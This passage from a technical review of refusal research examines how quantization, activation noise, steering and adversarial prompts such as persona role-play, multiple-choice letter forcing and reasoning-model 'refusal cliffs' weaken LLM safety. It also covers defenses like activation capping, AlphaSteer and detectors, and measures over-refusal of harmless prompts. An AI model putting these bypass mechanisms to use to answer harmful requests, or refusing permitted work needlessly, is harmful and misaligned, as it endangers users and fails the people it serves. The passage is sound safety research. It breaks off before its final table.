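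QuadA also helped against attacks in the prompt. One attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against the original Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% after ordinary preference training and 0.2% after QuadA. These figures don't rule out over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would also score close to zero.

### Noise in Llama-3-8B

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that activation noise weakens safety training, including *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) by Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz. Their own tests on Llama-3-8B compare noise with rounding. They scaled the noise to the standard deviation of the activations and used several judges, two of which appear in the table:

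| Change | Perplexity | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Noise at 8% of the standard deviation | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Noise at 10% | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% |
| Strongest noise tested | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% |

Rounding the weights doubled harmful compliance and raised perplexity only modestly. Noise doubled harmful compliance only after perplexity had risen by almost half, so it is less clear than in Llama-2-7B that refusal failed first. At the strongest noise level, HarmBench flagged slightly fewer answers as harmful, while Llama Guard flagged many more. Other classifiers have mistaken broken text for harmful content, and the same may have happened here.

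Rounding both weights and activations also had a much smaller effect than rounding activations alone did in Zhang and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, where 4-bit activations led to 55% harmful compliance. The models, requests and quantizers differed, so bit width alone is a poor guide to the risk.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also follow ordinary safety training with a few extra updates, which they make by comparing the model's performance under small, opposite changes to its weights. With weights and activations at 4 bits, ordinary safety training cut harmful compliance on HarmBench from 25.7% to 14.7%, and the extra updates cut it to 12.3%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training, which adds no noise, although such training had barely helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

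### Rounding what attention remembers

Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded only these stored vectors in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They counted the share of normal refusals that turned into compliance:

| Model | Bits | One scale per token | One scale per 64 coordinates | First two layers not rounded |
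|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 88.2% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 92.0% | 2.7% | 79.2% |

Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B was almost intact at 4 bits. At 3 bits, the model's perplexity rose to 31, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Refusal was more robust than fluency here, but the region hypothesis can explain harmful answers only if refusal is the less robust of the two. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, losing 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B is a less useful example because its perplexity was already 1,803 times normal at 6 bits, so it may have stopped refusing simply because it could no longer write a coherent reply.

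Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where outliers occur. Rounding with step $\Delta$ causes an average squared error of about $\Delta^2/12$. If a coordinate's range is a tenth of the outlier's, giving it its own scale makes its step 10 times smaller and its squared error 100 times smaller. Finer scales should therefore restore refusal when it depends on ordinary coordinates whose values the outlier's large step had erased. In Gemma-2-9B, they restored it without using more bits per value.

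This is indirect evidence that refusal in Gemma doesn't depend mainly on outlier coordinates, at least in its keys and values. But finer scales reduce errors in everything the model stores, and at 2 bits Gemma's perplexity had worsened sharply along with the collapse in refusal. Finer scales could therefore have restored refusal by repairing the whole model. Xu and colleagues also describe a second type of model, in which refusal depends on the outlier coordinates themselves and finer scales barely help, but none of the 11 models fell in the range they assign to this type.

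Rounding the keys alone accounted for at least 76% of the damage in eight of nine models. Keys determine which tokens receive attention, so refusal failed mostly because attention went to the wrong tokens. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, refusal steering worked mainly through the values.

Xu and colleagues also rounded one layer at a time, so every run disturbed the same number of layers. The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen2.5-7B and the fourth in Llama-3.1-8B, but layer 12 of 32 in Phi-3.5-mini and layer 31 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. For Phi-3.5-mini, Zhang and colleagues had identified only the first four layers as sensitive. Early layers are therefore not always the most sensitive, although the two studies disturbed different parts of the model.

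### Does the pattern of the error matter?

Most people who run quantized models on their own computers use versions with rounded weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of six models and several formats. In nine of them, a text-quality score stayed within two points of normal or improved while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Q4_K_M, a format that uses about 5 bits per weight, changed refusal by less than 3 points in every model. The largest drop in refusal came with an 8-point rise in the quality score, which suggests the score was a poor measure of damage.

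In every quantized version that Kadadekar examined, the refusal direction stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. But harmful prompts can produce a smaller component along an unchanged direction, so the direction's stability doesn't explain why refusal fell in some versions and not in others.

A change in refusal could come from the particular rounding error or from any error of the same size. To separate the two, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made copies of two models with the rounding error reversed, shuffled or replaced by Gaussian noise of equal size. This is close to the reversal test proposed earlier for random vectors, but applied to weights. Qwen2.5-3B received harmful requests with the opening of a compliant reply already supplied. Llama-3.2-3B received adversarial prompts and wrote its own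 opening. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Ordinary rounding made Qwen less safe and Llama more likely to refuse requests, including harmless ones written in the style of an attack. Reversing the rounding error reversed the direction of both estimated effects, although neither reversed version on its own differed significantly from the original model. Doubling the error increased both effects. The direction of the error mattered more than its size, whereas under the region hypothesis, real, reversed and random errors of the same size should all have weakened refusal.

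These errors may have been too small to take activations outside their usual range, in which case the region hypothesis makes no prediction. The average over six random errors is also rough. In Llama, the three shuffled errors reduced compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half as much as real rounding did, while the three Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5 points.

Rounding to 8 bits changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts when the opening was supplied, but about as many changed from refusal to harmful answer as the reverse. Such balance is possible only if a model starts with both refusals and harmful answers. In most of Zhang and colleagues' models, as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, harmful compliance started near zero, so even errors with no bias toward either outcome could only have raised it.

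Kaya also measured the activations' component along the refusal direction just before the reply. Real rounding lowered it in Qwen and raised it in Llama, consistent with their changes in behavior, and the reversed error had the opposite effect. But one Gaussian error lowered Qwen's component almost as much as real rounding without making the model more compliant. In Llama, the doubled error reduced compliance the most, even though it lowered the refusal component. If direction explains these changes in behavior, some of the directions involved must be ones that the difference in means doesn't capture.

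## Refusal failures caused by text alone

Steering, rounding and noise all interfere with the model's computation. With text alone, the model computes every activation normally, but some prompts still get it to answer a harmful request. These failures show whether refusal can fail while activations stay in their typical range.

### Atypical or harmless-looking

An adversarial prompt is a harmful request worded to get past refusal. Its activations may be atypical, meaning far from those of any normal text, whether harmful or harmless. Refusal failures with atypical activations would support the region hypothesis. The activations may instead be harmless-looking, meaning close to those of harmless requests and therefore within the typical range. Failures with harmless-looking activations would support the direction hypothesis.

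Distinguishing the two cases takes two distances, one to harmless text and one to harmful text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, calculated both. They projected activations into a smaller space and fitted a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to each kind of instruction. The distance from a projected activation $z$ to either group is then

$$d(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \,\Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)$$

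This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It counts a step as longer in directions where activations vary little, so it suits anisotropic data.

At the end of an adversarial prompt, where refusal is normally determined, activations often overlapped with the region for harmless requests. They moved toward the region for harmful requests as the model wrote its answer, almost at once in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The sample paired attacks with the harmful answers they produced, so it can't show how often this shift leads a model to stop partway through an answer.

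Liu and colleagues report only the difference between an activation's distances to the two groups. That difference is zero whether the activation is at distance 5 from both groups or at distance 500, so some of the activations in their study could also have been atypical.

### Norms on adversarial prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, averaged activation norms at each layer and token position, separately for adversarial and harmless prompts. The averages were broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral models, with small differences at particular layers.

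Individual prompts could have unusual norms that these averages don't show, and the comparison did not separate requests that the models refused from those they answered. Still, adversarial prompts can evidently work without a large change in norm. When random changes to a prompt's text produced extreme norms in the *Escaping Alignment* experiments described earlier, the replies seem to have been mostly broken text.

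### A boundary around refused requests

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that refusal works inside a closed region of activation space. They collected 32,507 prompts of three kinds: harmless prompts, harmful prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, and adversarial prompts from seven attack methods that succeeded. They mapped Vicuna-7B's activations at the last token with multidimensional scaling, which approximately preserves the distances between points.

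The activations of unsuccessful harmful prompts formed a compact cluster, whose edge Gao and colleagues call the safety boundary. Fewer than 40% of the adversarial activations fell inside the harmful region. They shifted out of it most in the early and middle layers.

This boundary surrounds harmful requests. Many harmless prompts are also outside it, so crossing it doesn't make an activation atypical. In the maps, adversarial activations scattered widely in early layers, which suggests that some were atypical, but in middle layers they lay closer to those of harmless prompts.

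To estimate how far away the boundary is, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful prompts a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat{u}$:

$$a' = a + r\,\hat{u}$$

Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. Resistance fell as the shift distance $r$ grew, and at the first layer it fell most steeply between $r = 10$ and $r = 20$. The researchers used the distance with the steepest fall as an estimate of the boundary. This distance increased with layer depth, which they interpret as the boundary expanding.

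Activation norms grow with depth, which could produce the same pattern, because a longer activation needs a larger shift to turn by the same angle. A random shift also changes several properties at once, as the random steering vectors discussed earlier do. It differs from an adversarial prompt, too, because it mostly moves activations in directions that text rarely moves them.

### Which harmless prompts to compare with

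Whether an adversarial prompt looks atypical depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. Gao and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Adversarial prompts often contain role-play or strange strings of characters, so they can lie far from ordinary instructions because of their style alone.

How clearly harmful prompts separate from harmless ones can depend on which harmless prompts are used. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects adversarial prompts from how the model's uncertainty changes across layers. Harmful prompts were harder to separate from safe prompts on sensitive subjects than from routine requests. *TERM* (2026) maps activations from Llama-3.1-8B against four sets of harmless prompts, and the layout changes with the set. Some families of attacks form their own clusters and others overlap with harmless prompts, but no single region contains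 all the attacks. The maps use t-SNE, and the paper treats them only as illustrations.

Sample size also affects where adversarial activations appear to lie. When Gao and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of layer 27 with 60 prompts of each kind, the adversarial activations lay close to the harmless ones. With 500 prompts of each kind, they were separate from both the harmless and the harmful activations.

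Whether a prompt's activations look harmful can also depend on the layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes activations that resemble those of harmful text in layers 16 to 20 and drift toward the region of compliance after about layer 22.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds that, in models that accept images, the activations for adversarial inputs occupy a region separate from those for refused and harmless inputs. Linear classifiers distinguish the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. This separation doesn't show that the adversarial region is atypical, because a classifier could also separate French prompts from English ones, and both are normal text.

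A better control would put harmless requests in the same adversarial wording. If their activations moved just as far from those of ordinary text, the wording would explain the shift. Comparing successful and unsuccessful attacks that use the same wording would then show whether greater distance makes refusal less likely.

### Reasoning models that recognize harm and answer anyway

In reasoning models, refusal can fail after the model has processed the request and begun to think. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed a refusal score through the reasoning text. They trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations to distinguish refusals from normal replies. With $w$ and $b$ as its learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ as a function that converts any number to a probability, the score for an activation $h$ is

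$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

In poorly aligned models, the score rose during thinking and leveled off, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models, such as the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that MLP blocks in Qwen3 models add most of their refusal signal just before the answer.

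The score measures the activation's component along one learned direction, not its distance from ordinary text. It also depends on the activation's norm, because $w \cdot h$ is proportional to the norm of $h$ when the direction is fixed. But if $b$ is close to zero, shortening an activation can only lower the probability to about 50%, so a fall well below that would require a change in direction.

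The high score during thinking doesn't prove that the model intended to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect harmfulness, which models represent separately from refusal.

Their interventions are better evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. They identified attention heads that lowered the score at the cliff, and switching off a small set of these reduced harmful compliance to below 10%. Making the model stop thinking early also increased refusals. Switching off too many heads can garble the text, so they tested replies only with the smaller sets.

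The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. After safety training on the 700 examples with the largest drops, harmful compliance in two distilled DeepSeek models fell from 31–32% to 3% and 5%. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered it to 1.0% and 2.5%. The models apparently needed little new training to refuse. A random set of 700 might have worked as well, and the results can't rule this out because the other selection methods kept at least 5,600 examples.

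### A drop at the first generated token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the start of the reasoning instead. They compared distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they found attention heads that contribute to refusal and used them to calculate a refusal vector $v_l$ for each layer. They then averaged the activations' projections onto these vectors over all $L$ layers:

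$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} h_{l,t}\cdot v_l$$

On harmful requests, the two kinds of model had partly similar scores while reading the prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped. The table gives the resulting increase in the gap between them, relative to the average size of their scores, and the harmful-compliance rates after two interventions at that token:

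| Reasoning model | Increase in gap | Unchanged | First token forced to be "Safety" | Refusal vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 189% | 37.4% | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20% | 49.2% | 20.1% | 15.0% |

Both interventions made the models much safer, so what happens at the first token clearly matters. It is less clear whether the drop in the score explains why the models are unsafe. The Qwen model had by far the smaller drop but answered more harmful requests. The Llama model's score also dropped on harmless prompts.

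This score, too, mixes length and direction. Late layers, where activations tend to be longest, can also dominate the average. Comparing two models at the same position doesn't remove these problems, because the models usually begin with different words. Chat models often start a refusal with "I", while the reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the opening word.

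Both studies tested distilled models based on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, so their results should be compatible. The refusal signal could drop at the first token, recover during reasoning and drop again before the answer. But Yin and colleagues measured one direction in the last layer, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers using vectors from another model. Computing both scores on the same replies would show whether the signal recovers or the two methods measure different things.

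### Answering with a single letter

Asking a question in multiple-choice form can suppress refusal almost completely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models received each question in its original form and as an open question. They almost always chose a letter, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

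Unlike the scores from the reasoning models, their main internal measure depends only on direction. In layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction:

| Prompt | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Open questions that the model usually refused | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple-choice form | 0.035 to 0.038 |
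| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

By this measure, the multiple-choice questions looked nearly harmless. A fall in cosine from 0.115 to 0.036 changes the angle to the refusal direction by only about 4.5 degrees, so an activation can lose most of its refusal component without moving far. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern much more weakly, and the samples were small.

The instruction to reply with only a letter mattered more than the multiple-choice options themselves. On questions Llama usually refused, its probability of starting with "I", which signals a refusal, was about 50% without the instruction and about 5% with it. The drop partly reflects obedience to the format, since "I" isn't a permitted answer. A single letter also conveys less than a written explanation, so the model may reasonably treat it as a less harmful reply.

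Epifantsev and colleagues attribute the suppression to attention heads that select the letter. Removing ten of them raised the probability that the response started with a refusal from below 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads had little effect. But these heads are mainly in layers 24 to 31, and the cosine was already low at layer 11. They may block refusal near the output, but they can't have caused the earlier loss of the refusal component.

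This comparison did not include norms or distances from ordinary text. But exam questions are common in ordinary text, so an atypical activation is an unlikely explanation. Among the failures caused by text, this is the clearest case of refusal weakening because a harmful request looks harmless along the refusal direction.

### Refusal as a narrow habit

Refusal may be easy to disrupt because models learn it as a few stock replies. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless instructions but more than 20% of those to harmful ones. In Llama-3-8B, half the replies to harmful instructions began the same way. They call such refusals an "outlier mode", meaning a narrow and improbable kind of output. The term is unrelated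 to outlier dimensions in activations.

In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. Refusals written for each request did not collapse into one reply. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on either fixed refusals or natural replies that explain the harm, and afterward on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives harmful compliance before and after that second stage:

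| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural safety replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Training on natural replies left every model safer at the end than training on fixed refusals, but much of that advantage existed before the second stage. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance rose more after training on natural replies (29.9 percentage points) than after training on fixed refusals (25.6 points). Fixed wording therefore explains only part of the fragility. The experiment concerns later changes to the weights, not unusual activations or adversarial prompts.

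The idea could still help explain why refusal would fail before fluency, which the region hypothesis doesn't. If refusal depends on producing one of a few openings, a disturbance that prevents those openings could stop refusal while leaving the model able to write many other replies. One test would be to add the same random vectors to two copies of a model, one trained on fixed refusals and the other on natural safety replies. If both copies refused equally often beforehand and stayed equally fluent afterward, but the one trained on fixed refusals gave more harmful answers, narrow training would be part of the reason refusal fails first.

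## Keeping activations in their usual range as a safeguard

QuadA trained models to keep refusing when noise disturbed their activations. Other safeguards don't add noise during training, but either move unusual activations back toward normal values or treat them as a warning sign. If refusal fails because activations leave their usual range, moving them back should restore it. But these safeguards control or measure only some directions, so they test narrower claims than this one.

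### An axis for the model's usual character

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but a prompt can get it to answer as a pirate, a ghost or an extremist. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured where this assistant character lies in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, the researchers collected 1,200 answers by pairing five system prompts with 240 questions. Another model judged how fully each answer played the role.

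They averaged the residual-stream activations over the tokens of the answers. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is the average for default answers minus the average for fully played roles:

$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}$$

This is the same calculation that gives the refusal direction, applied to characters instead of harmful and harmless requests.

Position on the axis partly predicts whether a model will give harmful answers. In one test, the first message gave the model a role and the second made a harmful request. The farther the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance wasn't the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from that end but "demon" led to more harmful answers.

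Models can also drift along the axis without any attack. They stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

### Capping the activations

Activation capping sets a minimum for the component along the axis. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the minimum, an activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\; 0)$$

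If the component is already above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula raises it to exactly $\tau$.

Lu and colleagues calculated the threshold from 912,000 of the answers they had collected, both default and role-played. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and chose the 25th, which they describe as close to the average for default answers. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the default Assistant lies near one extreme of the range of roles. Most role-played answers should then have lower values, which would put the default average well above the 25th percentile, unless the researchers counted percentiles from the Assistant end.

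If the minimum used for capping is the default average, about half of ordinary answers fall below it, so capping changes those too. It would then pull activations toward a typical value instead of only correcting unusual ones.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that later layers can undo a change made at only one point.

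Lu and colleagues measured the effect on safety with 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

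Many harmful answers also remained with capping. Without it, the persona prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%. The same questions without a persona produced harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

Harmful answers can fall without refusal returning. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the Assistant end, most replies still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice, and refusals rose only slightly in some models.

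### What capping leaves free

Capping fixes a lower limit for one component and leaves thousands of others alone. If it raises the component from $p$ to $\tau$, the new squared length is

$$\|h'\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \tau^2 - p^2$$

Suppose capping raises the component from 10% to 20% of the activation's length. The activation becomes about 1.5% longer and turns by less than 6 degrees. Capping would leave an activation 10 times its usual length unchanged as long as its component was above the minimum. Capping therefore tests direction, and its success does not support the length hypothesis.

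This result only weakly supports the region hypothesis. The edited activation has a normal value along one axis, but that value may be unusual in combination with the rest of an activation produced during role-play. The model still gave fewer harmful answers, so that one component seems to matter more than whether the whole activation looks typical.

Capping would also miss the dilution that random steering causes, because adding a long vector perpendicular to $v$ leaves $v \cdot h$ unchanged. A minimum on the cosine, $v\cdot h/\|h\|$, would catch the dilution.

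### Detecting unusual angles

A detector can look for unusual activations without changing them. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built one from 200 ordinary instructions and no harmful ones. At a chosen layer, it takes the direction $c$ along which the ordinary activations vary most, then measures the angle between $c$ and the activation at a new prompt's last token:

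$$\theta = \arccos\frac{h\cdot c}{\|h\|}$$

The score rises as $\theta$ moves away from the ordinary average in either direction. The detector uses only the angle, so it ignores length.

Llorente-Saguer tested it on 520 harmful prompts, 520 new ordinary prompts and 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process. The test used two small Qwen models, each in several versions, including one with the refusal direction removed from its weights. The table gives average angles, with standard deviations in parentheses for the first two groups. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random ordinary one.

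| Model | Ordinary | Harmful | Harmless but alarming | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 67° (15°) | 103° (2°) | 63° | 0.950 |
| Same, refusal removed | 67° (15°) | 103° (2°) | 63° | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chat | 101° (10°) | 75° (2°) | 102° | 0.942 |
| Same, refusal removed | 109° (14°) | 75° (3°) | 112° | 0.937 |

Harmful prompts have larger angles than ordinary ones in Qwen3.5 and smaller angles in Qwen2.5. This difference comes from the arbitrary sign of $c$, although Llorente-Saguer treats it as unexplained. Because $c$ is a direction of greatest variance, $-c$ would serve equally well. Reversing it in the Qwen2.5 chat model changes the angles from 101 and 75 degrees to 79 and 105, close to the pattern in Qwen3.5. The choice of sign doesn't affect the detector, which treats both directions alike.

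The harmful prompts' angles were only about 2.4 standard deviations from the ordinary average, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that about 5% of ordinary prompts scored as more unusual than a typical harmful one. The reported precision implies that a threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts would also flag 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flagged request in 100 would be harmful.

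### Recognizing harm without refusing

Removing the refusal mechanism hardly changed the detector's accuracy, and in Qwen3.5 it left the average angles almost unchanged. An unusual angle therefore neither causes nor prevents refusal.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that models represent harmful intent separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence for this, because the detector could simply be detecting the wording of its harmful prompts. Those prompts come from AdvBench, a collection of commands with very similar wording, and Llorente-Saguer names this similarity as the most likely reason their angles are so tightly clustered. A representation of that wording would remain after refusal is removed, just as a representation of harm would.

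The detector perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless but alarming ones at every layer and in every version of both models, including the base models. This also suggests that wording played a role. The alarming prompts come from XSTest, which consists largely of questions, so the detector could have separated questions from commands. Testing harmful and harmless requests with matched wording would settle this.

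### Adding refusal along rarely used directions

Adding the refusal direction to every prompt blocks attacks but also makes models refuse harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, make the added vector depend on the activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength and $\Delta$ is a matrix. Ideally, $\Delta h$ is zero for every harmless prompt and equals the refusal direction for every harmful one.

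The matrix $P$ takes care of the first condition. It keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of harmless activations, meaning the directions in which they all have a component of exactly zero. Whatever $\tilde{\Delta}$ does afterward, it then has nothing to act on when the prompt is harmless. Sheng and colleagues fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ by least squares so that about 2,000 harmful prompts produce the refusal direction $r$:

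$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}}\; \|\tilde{\Delta}PH_m - R\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\tilde{\Delta}P\|^2$$

The columns of $H_m$ are the harmful activations, and every column of $R$ is $r$. The second term keeps the matrix small to avoid overfitting.

About 14,000 harmless prompts probably leave no direction completely empty in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions in which harmless activations are smallest as empty. According to their algorithm, a setting of 0.6 selects 60% of all directions. This excludes outlier dimensions, whose values are large on ordinary prompts. The method also ignores the activation's overall length, because doubling $h$ doubles the correction and leaves the resulting direction the same.

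The table compares AlphaSteer with the unmodified models and with adding the refusal direction to every prompt. The attacks are seven kinds of adversarial prompt, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, unmodified | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Attacks refused, direction always added | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Attacks refused, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
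| Harmless answered, unmodified | 92.4% | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Harmless answered, direction always added | 4.0% | 71.6% | 6.0% |
| Harmless answered, AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

AlphaSteer blocked most attacks and barely affected harmless requests. For that to work, the attacks' activations must have components in directions that are rare in the activations of harmless prompts. So adversarial prompts that look harmless along the refusal direction can still be unusual in other directions. But the method adds a refusal signal instead of returning those other components to normal, so its success doesn't show that the unusual components caused the model's failure to refuse.

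### Unusual but legitimate requests

A safeguard based on ordinary activations may block legitimate but unusual requests. Sheng and colleagues address this by having AlphaSteer learn what is harmless from a broad sample, including 4,000 prompts from CoCoNot (a collection about when models should refuse) and 900 math problems. This leaves open how it treats harmless prompts unlike those in the sample.

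Canesse and colleagues tested this with their harmless neighbors of harmful prompts. The arrows show the change when they added AlphaSteer:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors answered | MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% → 87.7% | 97.1% → 73.8% | −2.5 |
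| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 65.8% | 98.8% → 94.8% | −10.2 |

Three models refused a modest share of the neighbors, but AlphaSteer made Llama refuse almost a quarter of them, mostly ones that shared a harmful prompt's structure but not its alarming words. An unusual format was apparently enough to trigger refusal. The losses on MMLU may have a similar cause, since its multiple-choice prompts don't resemble typical instructions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also found a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer than for its own method, especially in Qwen2.5-7B.

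The objection applies less directly to capping, which doesn't block anything. With capping on, Qwen still agreed to play an information broker in an insider-trading scheme, but it suggested legal alternatives or declined the harmful requests. It also kept offering emotional support to a user who was withdrawing from other people, while encouraging the user to stay in touch with them. But these are single conversations, and the four ability tests did not measure refusal of harmless requests. Fiction and role-play are the obvious cases to test, because every character other than the Assistant counts as a departure from normal on the axis.

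Training detectors on a wider sample of harmless prompts helps reduce false alarms but can also make them miss more attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* added harmless prompts with alarming words to the training data of seven detectors. For SaP, which draws a safe region at one layer, false alarms on such prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but detection of attacks fell from 73% to 41%. Enlarging the region to admit more harmless prompts also admitted more attacks.

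The same paper proposes a detector that follows a prompt through all the layers. At each layer, it ranks 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new one and records how high the harmless ones rank. It then flags prompts whose whole sequence of ranks is unlike that of harmless prompts, so a prompt can be unusual at one layer without being flagged. The detector caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

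### Training harm and refusal to appear together

*HARC* fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction, without setting a range for activations. It targets both directions because attacks can suppress one and leave the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, persona prompts suppressed refusal but not harmfulness, while persuasive rewording did the opposite. CodeAttack prompts, which disguise a request as a programming task, suppressed both.

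Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at a later control token and the refusal direction. The training penalties for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

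The method penalizes each cosine that falls below the margin $m$ on harmful prompts or rises above zero on harmless ones. It applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions measured on those tokens. Two more loss terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its usual predictions on harmless prompts.

Neither penalty explicitly links the two directions, since each cosine can meet its target independently. The directions still became more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama). Because the penalties use cosines, they don't constrain length.

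The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The first column averages four kinds of attack, and the last averages five ability tests:

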